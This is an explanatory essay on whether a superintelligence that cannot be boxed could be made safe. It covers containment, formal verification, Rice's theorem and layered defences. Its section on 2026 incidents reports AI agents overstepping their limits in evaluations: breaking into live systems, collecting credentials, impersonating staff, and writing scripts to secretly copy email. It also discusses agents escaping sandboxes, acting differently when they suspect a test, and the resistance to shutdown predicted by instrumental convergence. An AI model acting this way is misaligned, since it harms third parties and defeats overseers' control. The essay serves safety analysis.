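# Can a superintelligent AI that cannot be contained be made safe? Containment, design analysis and the limits of verification

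## The question and the terms it needs

Containment, or boxing, means limiting what a running AI system can affect, either by isolating it physically or by restricting its inputs and outputs. A laboratory that keeps a model on a computer without a network connection is containing it. A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than the best humans in practically every field, might find a way out of any isolation that people know how to build. If so, its builders would have to establish its safety by other means before running it, because they might be unable to correct a mistake afterwards.

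The other means is design analysis, the attempt to establish how a system will behave by studying its design, code or trained parameters instead of running it and watching. Whether it could be enough for a system that cannot be contained depends on what people can prove about programs and how far those proofs apply to the real world.

### Three meanings of "cannot be contained"

People who say that a superintelligence "cannot be contained" may mean that no box is secure. Any box that lets useful output through has a channel to a person, whom the system could persuade or deceive. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reports that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that even a minimal channel rules out a full guarantee of safety. This is a forecast about whether a system could get past its guards. It may well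 be right, but it depends on how capable the system is and how good the box is.

Alfonseca and colleagues use "contained" differently in their title. They suppose a perfect box in which experts could test the AI at leisure, and ask whether the experts could verify that it is harmless. Under their definition, a machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. A sealed vault would not qualify, because it stops harmless actions as well as harmful ones. They claim that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether to let the machine act, and they offer a proof.

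A more practical worry is that a contained superintelligence would be useless. Builders who put one in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, would forgo the benefits they built it for, because an AI has to interact with the world to be of use (*Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book). They could instead limit how the AI interacts, though each limit that adds some security also makes the AI somewhat less useful. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested restricting the answers to yes or no.

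Asking whether design alone could be enough assumes that containment fails. This makes the claim about algorithms more important, because design analysis tries to decide in advance whether a system will do harm. If nobody could ever do that for any system worth building, design analysis would fail too.

### Limiting abilities and shaping goals

Bostrom divides the methods for controlling an AI into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do, as with the computer that has no network connection. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants to do. For instance, its builders might give it goals that concern only a small part of the world, so that it has no reason to interfere with the rest, which Bostrom calls domesticity. In an IEET essay on the book, John Danaher notes that on Bostrom's view either kind of method has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent,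 because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain. Builders can combine the two, and *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, records Bostrom's view that they should look for the set of methods that fits the situation rather than a single best one.

Design analysis is a way of finding out whether a method works, and engineers can apply it to either side of this division, to a restriction as readily as to a goal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda built around mathematical guarantees, leaves open both how developers produced the AI at the core and what sort of box they put around it.

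### A program that must stay in its folder

The technical terms are easier to define with a small program than with a superintelligence. These ten lines of Python prompt for a file name and some text, then save the text under that name in the folder where a user called Ana keeps her notes.

```
1   FOLDER = "/home/ana/notes/"
2   while True:
3       name = input("File name: ")
4       text = input("Text: ")
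5       if "/" in name:
6           print("Refused")
7           continue
8       path = FOLDER + name
9       with open(path, "w") as f:
10          f.write(text)
```

Every file that the program creates or changes must be in `/home/ana/notes`. A precise statement like this of what a system must or must not do is called a specification. This one may not cover everything Ana wants, because the program could overwrite last week's notes and still comply.

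A tester could try a thousand ordinary file names and find every file in the right place. If lines 5 to 7 were deleted, the same tests would give the same results, but a user who typed `../diary.txt` would overwrite a file in the folder above, because two dots stand for the parent folder. Evaluations of AI models have the same limit. According to ARIA, the British research funding agency, the evaluator samples a model's answers to a finite set of questions and uses them to estimate how often it behaves unsafely. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release.

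Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the model covers. The proof for the ten-line program is short. Only lines 9 and 10 touch a file, and they run only when the name contains no slash. The path is then the folder's address with a slash-free name at the end. On Unix-like systems, such a path points to an entry directly inside the folder, unless the name is empty, one dot or two dots. Those names point to the folder itself or its parent, and the operating system does not let a program write text to a folder. So no name breaks the rule, including names that no tester would think of.

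The argument depends on assumptions, though. Suppose the folder contains a symbolic link named `monday`, an entry that redirects to a file elsewhere. A user who types `monday` overwrites that other file. Every step of the proof was valid, but its model of the file system did not include links. A proof's trusted base is everything one must assume correct, without proof, for the proof to hold in reality. Here it includes the absence of links, the Python interpreter, the operating system, the hardware, and whoever or whatever checked the proof. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) lists the trusted base for a proof about the software through which an AI acts, including the safety policy as written, the proof tool and its compiler, and the assumption that every real effect on the outside world passes through the modelled interface.

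These assumptions can fail in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have broken formally verified systems by interfering with the physical properties of the underlying hardware. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They are right, and this is the main attraction of proof when the adversary may be cleverer than its guards. But Ana's proof establishes impossibility only in the model, and the real link called `monday` may behave differently.

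A sandbox protects the diary differently, through containment on a small scale. The operating system refuses any write outside the folder, whatever the program attempts, so Ana can delete lines 5 to 7 without losing any protection. But she learns nothing about the program, and she now depends on the sandbox, which is itself complicated software. Moon and Varshney note that operators audit the common sandboxes but do not prove them correct. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw that existed for nearly a decade in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and allowed a program to gain privileges it should not have had.

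To check programs by many authors against the same rule, Ana needs a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether a system meets a specification. A verifier is sound if it never passes a program that breaks the rule, and complete if it passes every program that obeys it. A verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete, but neither is useful. A more realistic verifier might pass only programs that build every path the way lines 5 to 8 do. Within the model, that verifier is sound, but it is incomplete because it rejects a program that only ever writes to one fixed file in the folder, which also obeys the rule. Where a violation could be catastrophic, soundness is essential, even though it means some good programs fail the check.

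No verifier can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish for all programs. The question "does this program ever write outside the folder?" is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will end. A program could write to the diary only when some long calculation ends, so deciding whether it writes there can require deciding whether the calculation ends. Individual programs may still be easy to decide, as Alfonseca and colleagues note when they define the halting problem, which is Turing's question. The proof about Ana's ten lines took a paragraph. A commenter on the forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* concludes that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified, and need not worry about programs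 that they would never write.

### What a proof about an AI would be a proof of

Anyone who has read the ten lines knows the program's whole logic. That isn't true of the code for an AI built on a neural network, because most of the AI's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often many billions) set by training. Analysts can then study four things, and a proof about one seldom establishes much about the others.

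The architecture is the design of the system: its components, how they connect, and how it learns and acts. A proof about the architecture alone has to hold for every possible setting of the weights. Such a proof might show that each output is one of five permitted commands, but it could hardly show that the system picks the right command, since some settings would make it pick the wrong one.

The training code is the program that adjusts the weights. An engineer could prove that it makes each adjustment exactly as the training algorithm specifies, but the resulting weights would still depend on the data and the starting values. Correct code also does not guarantee that the system will have the intended goals. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system may fail to internalise its goals even when developers specify them correctly. For example, a system could maximise a reward that humans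 give it by taking control of the mechanism that delivers the reward.

A trained system's fixed weights determine how inputs lead to outputs, and a proof can address that relation directly. Further training changes the weights, so the proof no longer applies. An output is only text or numbers, and whether the words "delete all" destroy anything depends on the software that receives them. Proving something about consequences, such as that nobody comes to harm, therefore also requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without one, a verifier can handle only specifications about inputs and outputs.

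That leaves the deployed system, which consists of the weights, the software that turns outputs into actions, and the tools the system can use, such as a web browser or a bank account. Proofs at this level can sometimes ignore the weights. If a superintelligence typed the file names instead of a human user, the argument about lines 5 to 7 would still hold, provided that the program is the AI's only way to act. But the argument covers only where the files go, not what the superintelligence writes in the notes that Ana will read the next morning. A proof also covers only the tools that were present when someone proved it, so its conclusion may no longer hold once a new tool is added.

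A whole system can be easier to specify formally than its parts. Nobody has formally defined what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can state formally that the car must not hit one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend system-level specifications for this reason.

### Design and containment together

A system's design may be safe or unsafe, and the system may or may not be contained. The four combinations have the following results for Ana's program.

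| | In a sandbox | No sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe design** (lines 5 to 7 present) | The diary survives a failure of either protection | The diary is safe while the proof's assumptions hold |
| **Unsafe design** (lines 5 to 7 missing) | The diary is safe while the sandbox holds | The first user to type `../diary.txt` overwrites it |

An AI that is contained and has no wish to escape belongs at the top left, a pairing that *Superintelligence 14* mentions as a natural one. Containing a system with an unsafe design gives its builders time, though perhaps not much, because *Superintelligence 13* raises the possibility that a less careful developer's unconstrained AI could overtake it. If containment doesn't work on a superintelligence, the left-hand column is unavailable, and safety depends on the row, meaning whether the system has a safe design.

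The builders may not know whether their system is safe. While containment works, a safe system and an unsafe one can behave alike, particularly if the unsafe one can recognise when it is being tested. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world in which advanced AI turns out to be safe from one in which people have very high confidence beforehand that it is. Developers who intend to run a system they cannot contain need that confidence, which a system that merely happens to be safe would not give them.

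A careful reader can settle all this for ten lines of Python in an afternoon, but for a superintelligence every step is in doubt. How much does containment that may eventually fail add to a good design, and what do builders lose without it? Does the proof that no general test for harm exists still allow proofs about particular systems? How large a program have people managed to verify, and what still went wrong in the verified ones? Can the same methods verify a neural network itself, or only the software between it and the world? Someone also has to define "safe" and supply a world model accurate enough for the proof to be useful, and a guarantee about today's system may no longer hold once the system starts to change itself. Finally, how much evidence, set out in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), should be enough to justify switching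 the system on?

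## What containment adds to a design, and what is lost without it

Developers who put a carefully designed AI system in a box must decide how much to rely on the box. *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, recommends designing the system as if the box did not exist, then building the box anyway.

### Designing as if the box did not exist

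The principle is to design the AI so that it and its operators never come into conflict. If an AI has an off-switch, its developers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it. If the AI isn't ready to act on the internet, they should look for a design that would do nothing there even with access. Arbital suggests pretending that the AI will suddenly get access on Tuesday. The developers should then disconnect the computers as a fallback.

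Nuclear engineers build a concrete shell around a reactor in case the core melts down, but they design the reactor so that they don't expect to need the shell. If an AI tries to leave its box, its developers should be as surprised as those engineers would be by a meltdown. Even if the box held, they should look for the assumption that failed.

A failed escape attempt is serious because of how an AI pursues a task, which is by searching through possible plans for one that would achieve it. A developer who relies on the box lets the AI search for a way out and bets that there is none to find. To be confident, the developer would have to rule out every plan the AI might consider, but people can only list the escape routes they have thought of. The developer doesn't need such a list if the AI never starts searching for a way out. Arbital adds that everything inside the computer follows from what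 its builders set running, so a harmful search is their mistake whether or not it succeeds.

Developers should therefore prefer an AI that works out the right action, or one that doesn't think about a dangerous subject, to one that chooses harmful actions and has to be stopped. The article also links to an "omnipotence test", in which developers consider whether the AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-powerful and all-knowing. If it would, they are relying on the AI's weakness for safety.

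Nobody knows how to build a system that passes, and Arbital calls this a major open problem. The main obstacle is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. A robot cannot fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, so a capable enough search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to prevent anyone from switching the robot off, even if it has no separate wish to survive.

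Suppose developers add a shutdown button to a robot that fetches coffee, then adjust the robot's goals to keep it from interfering with shutdown. Each adjustment blocks one plan, and the robot's search moves on to the nearest plan still open. If the goals give value to the button's existence, the robot protects the button and keeps people from pressing it. If the developers change this to give value to the button being pressed whenever humans want it pressed, the robot gains a reason to influence what humans want. If they give value to switching off after a press, the robot first builds a second machine to fetch the coffee. They could try to stop the robot from thinking about the button, but the button is part of the world, and a good general method of explaining the world will tend to rediscover it.

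The principle therefore describes a goal but includes no method for reaching it and no way for developers to tell whether they have reached it. They may wrongly believe that no harmful search is running, which is a good reason to have the fallback.

### The arithmetic of layers

For a rough estimate of what the fallback is worth, assume that a safe design does no harm wherever it runs and that an unsafe one does harm if it gets out. Then:

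Risk = P(design unsafe) × P(containment fails, given an unsafe design)

If a design has a 1 in 10 chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe system would escape containment 1 time in 10, the risk of an unsafe system escaping is 1 in 100. Without containment, the risk is 1 in 10. To bring it back to 1 in 100, the developers would have to reduce the chance of an unsafe design to 1 in 100.

The second factor is conditional on an unsafe design. A safe system does not try to escape, so a laboratory could record thousands of runs without incident in a box that an unsafe system would escape within an hour. Only systems that try to get out provide direct evidence about this factor, and nobody has such evidence from a superintelligence.

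Defence in depth means using several protections, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. A laboratory might combine network isolation, a filter on outputs, an automatic monitor, a human reviewer and an emergency shutdown. Suppose each layer fails one time in ten against an unsafe system. The chance that all five fail depends heavily on whether they fail for separate reasons. The last column of the table again uses a one-in-ten chance that the design is unsafe.

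| Five layers | Chance that all fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each fails 1 time in 10, independently | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Each fails 1 time in 10, and a tenth of those failures have one shared cause | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Each fails 1 time in 10, always from the same cause | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| More capable AI: each fails 1 time in 2, independently | 1 in 32 | 1 in 320 |
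| Still more capable AI: each fails 9 times in 10, independently | About 59 in 100 | About 1 in 17 |
| No containment | Certain | 1 in 10 |

In the second row, a single cause, such as an administrator's mistake, disables all five layers one time in a hundred. This makes total failure a thousand times more likely than in the first row. More layers of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable them too. The laboratory would do better to find and remove that cause.

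A more capable AI is more likely to defeat all the layers, even when they are independent. If it is five times as likely to defeat each of five layers, it is more than 3,000 times as likely to defeat all five. It may also create a shared cause of failure, for example by persuading the one person who administers every layer to disable them.

The same arithmetic supports the rule of designing as if the box did not exist. As the chance that the box fails approaches one, the overall risk approaches the chance that the design is unsafe. Suppose a box fails one time in a hundred, and developers who trust it work less carefully, so the chance of an unsafe design rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2. Their overall risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, which they might still accept. But if they build a successor with the same care and it can always defeat the box, their risk is 1 in 2, compared with 1 in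 10 for more careful developers. The box is still worth adding because it lowers the risk whenever it has any chance of holding.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

Laboratory tests in 2026 provided evidence about both factors. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) repeatedly reached outside systems during these tests. In July, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of the platform's servers and obtained limited private data.

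OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that models in six runs had gained access to the live systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). The most serious incident exposed passwords or similar credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September, according to Hindustan Times (*‘Significant loss of control’*).

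On 25 September, OpenAI said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). Five days later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described aggressive probing and two failed hacking attempts, but found no access to non-public information.

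India's cybersecurity agency announced on 15 October that AI models being tested had broken into Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records (The Straits Times, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says*, 2026). The agency did not name the developers or the victims, so its cases may overlap with those already disclosed.

In the same month, agents in another company's alignment evaluation probed the website of the research institute Epoch AI and impersonated staff, but did not reach any private data (Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026)). The Polish site GeekWeek reported in *Niewinny asystent?* that the agents ran on Google's Gemini and that the researchers had to stop the tests.

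Detection was poor throughout. None of the Indian organisations noticed the intrusions themselves, and neither did the two that Anthropic had reached when it published its account. OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission, but OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the agents were doing. By contrast, a reactor operator would be expected to notice a meltdown. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued in December that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

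Anthropic's account also contains a clear example of a shared cause. Anthropic and an outside partner misunderstood each other, so both believed that the test machines had no internet access, and the instructions to the models repeated the error. Neither company had checked thoroughly enough to catch it. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it puts on released models, to measure what the models could do without them. It says that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and it concludes that evaluations need defence in depth. But testers will often have a reason to switch off a layer of defence, which then adds nothing to the calculation.

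Design and containment can also fail together. OpenAI concluded that its breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to solve difficult exercises, and OpenAI reports that some stopped working on their own task and began collecting credentials and access that might help the group. This resembles the coffee problem, because a search the developers wanted led to others they did not want. Anthropic judges its own incidents closer to an operational failure and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own.

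These are mostly the companies' own accounts of their failures. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI agents, but OpenAI asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The incidents are good evidence that isolation, as leading laboratories practised it in 2026, did not reliably hold the systems they already had. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. In Anthropic's cases the models could reach the internet and used basic techniques, so stronger isolation might have held them. The limited damage is no reason for comfort, because the companies could still stop the agents, investigate and change their methods, and they might not have that chance with a far more capable system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley,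 told an audience in November that significant losses of control were already happening, so far only in cyberspace, but that they could easily occur in financial markets (Hindustan Times).

Anthropic found problems in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a laboratory that does hundreds of thousands of runs should expect several failures.

### Losing trial and error

Both companies learned from these failures because they could respond to them. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed large training runs and increased its monitoring.

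Engineers have improved most technologies by building something, watching it go wrong and building a better one. Containment makes this possible for a dangerous system, because a mistake inside the box ruins only a test run. The formula for a single system leaves this benefit out. If developers survive a mistake and understand it, their next design is less likely to be unsafe, so containing one system can also lower the first factor for the next.

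Developers of a system that cannot be contained have no safe way to try out the full system, so they need to establish its safety before running it. They could still test components, simulate the system or run a weaker version. But results from the weaker version are useful only if the stronger one behaves in the same way, and its ability to defeat safeguards is likely to differ. Ana, the user of the ten-line program, could run it without a sandbox, lose her diary and restore it from a backup, but there may be no way to recover from a disaster on the scale that people fear from a superintelligence.

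With neural networks, it is unclear when the first run begins, because the system is already acting during training. To train an agent, developers have it attempt tasks many times and adjust its weights according to the results. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised message between its agents to 12 May, during a training run, about two months before the break-in. Analysts who wait for the finished weights may therefore start too late. Either someone has to establish in advance that the training process is safe, or the training has to take place inside containment that holds.

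### Studying the system inside and releasing it later

Developers who trust their box can build the system first, observe it in isolation and release it once they are satisfied. Even with the perfect box that Alfonseca and colleagues imagine, developers would have to predict the system's behaviour in the world from its behaviour in the box.

Ana's program is easy to predict because nothing in its ten lines depends on where they run. It treats a file name the same way inside a sandbox and outside it. She could add a line that checks whether the folder above is writable, and another that overwrites her diary if it is. The two versions would behave identically in every sandboxed test, so she would have to read the code to tell them apart before running them outside the sandbox.

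An AI can draw the same distinction without being programmed to, if it forms a view about whether its surroundings are real. The models in Anthropic's incidents formed such views, and were mostly wrong. One recognised that a step it was considering would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead. An older model continued after realising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but they do show that behaviour can depend on what a model believes about its situation and how it responds to that belief. In simulations that Anthropic built to tempt its models, recent models used, tried to use or looked at things outside their sandbox 21 to 32 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent or less when their instructions described the sandbox and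 its rules (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026)).

A dangerous system that suspects a test may behave well in containment, while one that would be careful if it knew real people could suffer may behave badly. Observers also cannot see what a system would do with money, the ability to copy itself or people to influence, because it has none of these in containment. Developers can make the test more realistic, but the most realistic test gives the system real access, which containment is meant to prevent. Anthropic asks how the field should weigh the realism of internet access during testing against its risks, and does not claim to have an answer.

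A system's behaviour in containment predicts its behaviour after release if the differences between the two settings don't affect its choices. If the system can recognise those differences, observation alone can't establish this. Analysts would have to show it from the design or the weights, so a plan to test the system in containment and release it later still relies on design analysis at the most important step.

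Alfonseca and colleagues quote Roman Yampolskiy's harsher conclusion that nobody should let the AI out of the box under any circumstances. That would remove the need to predict how it behaves after release, but the risk of escape would still accumulate over time. A box with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at some point in fifty years.

Permanent confinement also makes the system much less useful, and its remaining output can still be dangerous. Under Yampolskiy's yes-or-no restriction, each answer carries one bit of information, but twenty answers can pick out one option from more than a million. An operator who builds a factory or releases a drug based on those answers lets the AI affect the world. The more useful its advice is, the more often people will act on it, even when they cannot check it. Anyone who accepts Yampolskiy's view and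 believes that no box can hold a superintelligence must conclude that nobody should build one.

### Could a safety measure make the failure worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that additional protection can do harm even if developers don't become careless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The bystander should refuse, because the chalk would let her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

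Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, defined as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will certainly occur. The second is that the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. The third is that safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure. The fourth is that nobody should do something they expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking front doors, since a locked door does not help make burglars more dangerous.

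Containment fits the chalk example closely. A box that stops weak systems but not strong ones would prevent the small accidents that might have alarmed people, and so allow development to continue until a large failure. Events at OpenAI followed this pattern during one week in July. After agents caused an outage, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its evaluations. The break-in at Hugging Face came a few days later.

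Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters rarer would not be enough, since on this argument a longer wait makes the next disaster worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast, because every protection depends on people and devices whose reliability has an upper limit. Safety also requires increasing precision, while a powerful system can do great damage at random. Even if developers used AI to improve safety as fast as it increased the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause a disaster.

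Dropping the assumption that failure is certain does not by itself defeat the argument. Suppose that without a safety measure, an early failure kills 10,000 people and no further failure follows, while with the measure, any failure comes later and kills all eight billion. The measure would have to reduce the chance of the later failure to 1 in 800,000 for the expected number of deaths to be equal.

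Other critics would accept that failure is coming and try to limit its damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, and that some damage, such as deaths, is irreversible. They also worry about measures that spread failures out in time. If damage grows with the square of an AI's power, a failure at power 5 does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure at power 2 or power 8 does an average of 34 units, although the average power is still 5. But they concede that some measures both prevent failure and limit its damage, as handles fixed to the rock would for the climber, and that these could be a great idea.

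The third group, whom the authors call holists, looks beyond the first failure. Holists suggest that people may learn from it, or that the benefits of AI may outweigh even a final catastrophe. They also suggest that the catastrophe may come whatever anyone does, in which case preventing smaller disasters beforehand still saves lives. The authors consider the sum of benefits too speculative to rely on. They answer the last suggestion by arguing that nobody can be sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligence might ignore people. This reply does not contradict their first premise, because failure as they define it requires only 10,000 deaths, but it makes certainty about failure harder to defend.

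In the climbing analogy, where chalk stands for safety measures, the reply to the point about learning is that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This holds only if the climber cannot get high without chalk. If AI developers would keep building more powerful systems with or without safety measures, withholding the measures adds early disasters without preventing the late one. The argument therefore depends on whether developers would stop without the protection or competition would keep them going. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot" and delayed major training runs, so a relatively small failure did slow development. But further disclosures followed in the autumn, and on 18 November OpenAI reported that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email, though it never ran them (Hindustan Times).

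Even if all four premises hold for containment, they need not hold for every safe design. Chalk is harmful because it stops protecting climbers at a height where a fall is fatal. A design that would be safe at any level of power, as the omnipotence test demands, would have no such limit. But developers who wrongly believed they had such a design would build more powerful AI with more confidence than any box could give them, so a method for checking designs has to be very good at rejecting unsafe ones.

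## The proof that no general test for harm exists, and what it leaves possible

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can recognise every harmful program is short and correct, but readers often conclude more from it than it supports. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, for example, Haider counts it among several results that "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment".

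### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They imagine two functions. Harm(R, D) returns true if running R on D would harm humans, and false otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, blocks the run if the result is true and allows it otherwise. They call a machine containable if a strategy like Control works for it.

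Harm must give its answer without hurting anyone, so it cannot run R in the world and observe the result. The authors infer that it must simulate the run in isolation. That doesn't follow, because the proof about Ana's ten lines established what her program would do without running or simulating it. However, the authors' proof doesn't depend on this inference.

The proof takes any program T and any input I, and wraps them in a new program:

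```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    run(T, I)
    harm_humans()
```

Running T on I is pure calculation and harms nobody. The last line stands for any action that harms people and takes a finite time. That action starts only if the calculation ends, so the new program harms people exactly when T halts on I.

Suppose someone had written a version of Harm that always answered correctly. They could then find out whether T halts on I by applying Harm to the wrapped program, without running it. An answer of "true" would mean that T halts, and "false" would mean that it runs forever. This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve. Harm therefore cannot exist. Control cannot exist either, because whether it blocked the run would show whether T halts.

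This argument does not depend on intelligence, or even on harm. The same proof works if the last line overwrites Ana's diary or prints "hello". To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any program on any input and that its language contains an operation that harms humans. They say both must be true because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex. They conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

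A machine that fits this assumption as closely as possible would run any program it receives, including programs that call `harm_humans()`. Even though the machine is fixed, no algorithm can sort all its possible inputs into harmful and harmless ones. But a builder deciding whether to switch it on can easily tell that it is unsafe, because someone could give it a program that only calls `harm_humans()`. Sorting the inputs is a problem only for a builder who has already accepted a machine that does harm on request.

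A machine can also simulate any program without acting on the results. A Python interpreter with no access to files can run any calculation, but no calculation will overwrite the diary. This is a counterexample to Haider's argument that a superintelligence would be at least as complex as any Turing machine, so predicting whether it will do harm must be undecidable too. The interpreter is just as complex in the relevant sense, yet predicting whether it will overwrite the diary is trivial.

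### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. As *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) states it, no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does, not how its code is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the usual proof, which wraps one program in another much as Alfonseca and colleagues do. Suppose that a program that never returns anything lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. (If a program that never returns anything has the property, let q be one that lacks it, and the argument runs the other way.) For any program T and input I, we can build a new program that runs T on I, discards the result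 and then behaves like q. The new program has the property if T halts on I and lacks it if T runs forever, so a test for the property would also be a test for halting.

Harm is one such property. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that being superintelligent is another, so people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived. Strictly, Rice's theorem covers only the function a program computes, which relates its inputs to its final outputs. It does not cover what the program does during a run, such as overwriting a file. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a close relative of the theorem to such observable behaviour.

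Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly when they apply it to any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. Gumbau Mezquita notes that structural properties, such as having at most 100 states, are decidable. This exception makes verification possible. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever writes to a file, because that is a semantic property. But anyone can read a program's text to see whether it contains a command that can write to a file, provided that the language doesn't let programmers disguise such commands. If the text contains none, the program will never write to a file. The check is incomplete only because some programs contain such a command but never execute it.

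Textbook proofs that halting is undecidable use a program that runs the supposed halting test on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts, which can make the result look like a trick. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* gives a computer-checked proof that avoids self-reference. It starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to tell whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. No such method exists, so no general test can tell whether ordinary-looking programs that search for these solutions will halt.

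### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge responded to the paper a month after it appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers study particular programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Some programs are entirely predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

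Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They argue that it cannot help with superintelligence, because such a machine would use a Turing-complete language (one in which people can write any program) and take the state of the world as its input. But Ana's program is written in Python, which is Turing-complete, and accepts any text that a user can type, and the proof still covers every case in its model. Some programs in a Turing-complete language are impossible to analyse, but people can still choose to write ones that can be analysed. Their stronger argument is that problems such as epidemics and climate change leave little room for tight restrictions. This may well be true, but it is a claim about how hard the engineering would be.

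CSER adds that builders could design an AI that never executes arbitrary subroutines. This restriction would now make AI agents much less useful, because the agents of 2026 often write and run their own code. Builders could instead restrict what that code can access, as with the interpreter that cannot access files.

CSER also says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That is plausible for programs that people write line by line, but a neural network's weights are produced by training. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular trained network, but training doesn't select for networks that are easy to analyse. CSER concedes that programs can be too complex to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

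Some harmless programs do lack a proof, at least in any one system of mathematics. Let F be a consistent set of axioms and rules, strong enough for arithmetic, and consider this program:

```
for proof in all_proofs(F):
    if proves_contradiction(proof):
        overwrite_diary()
```

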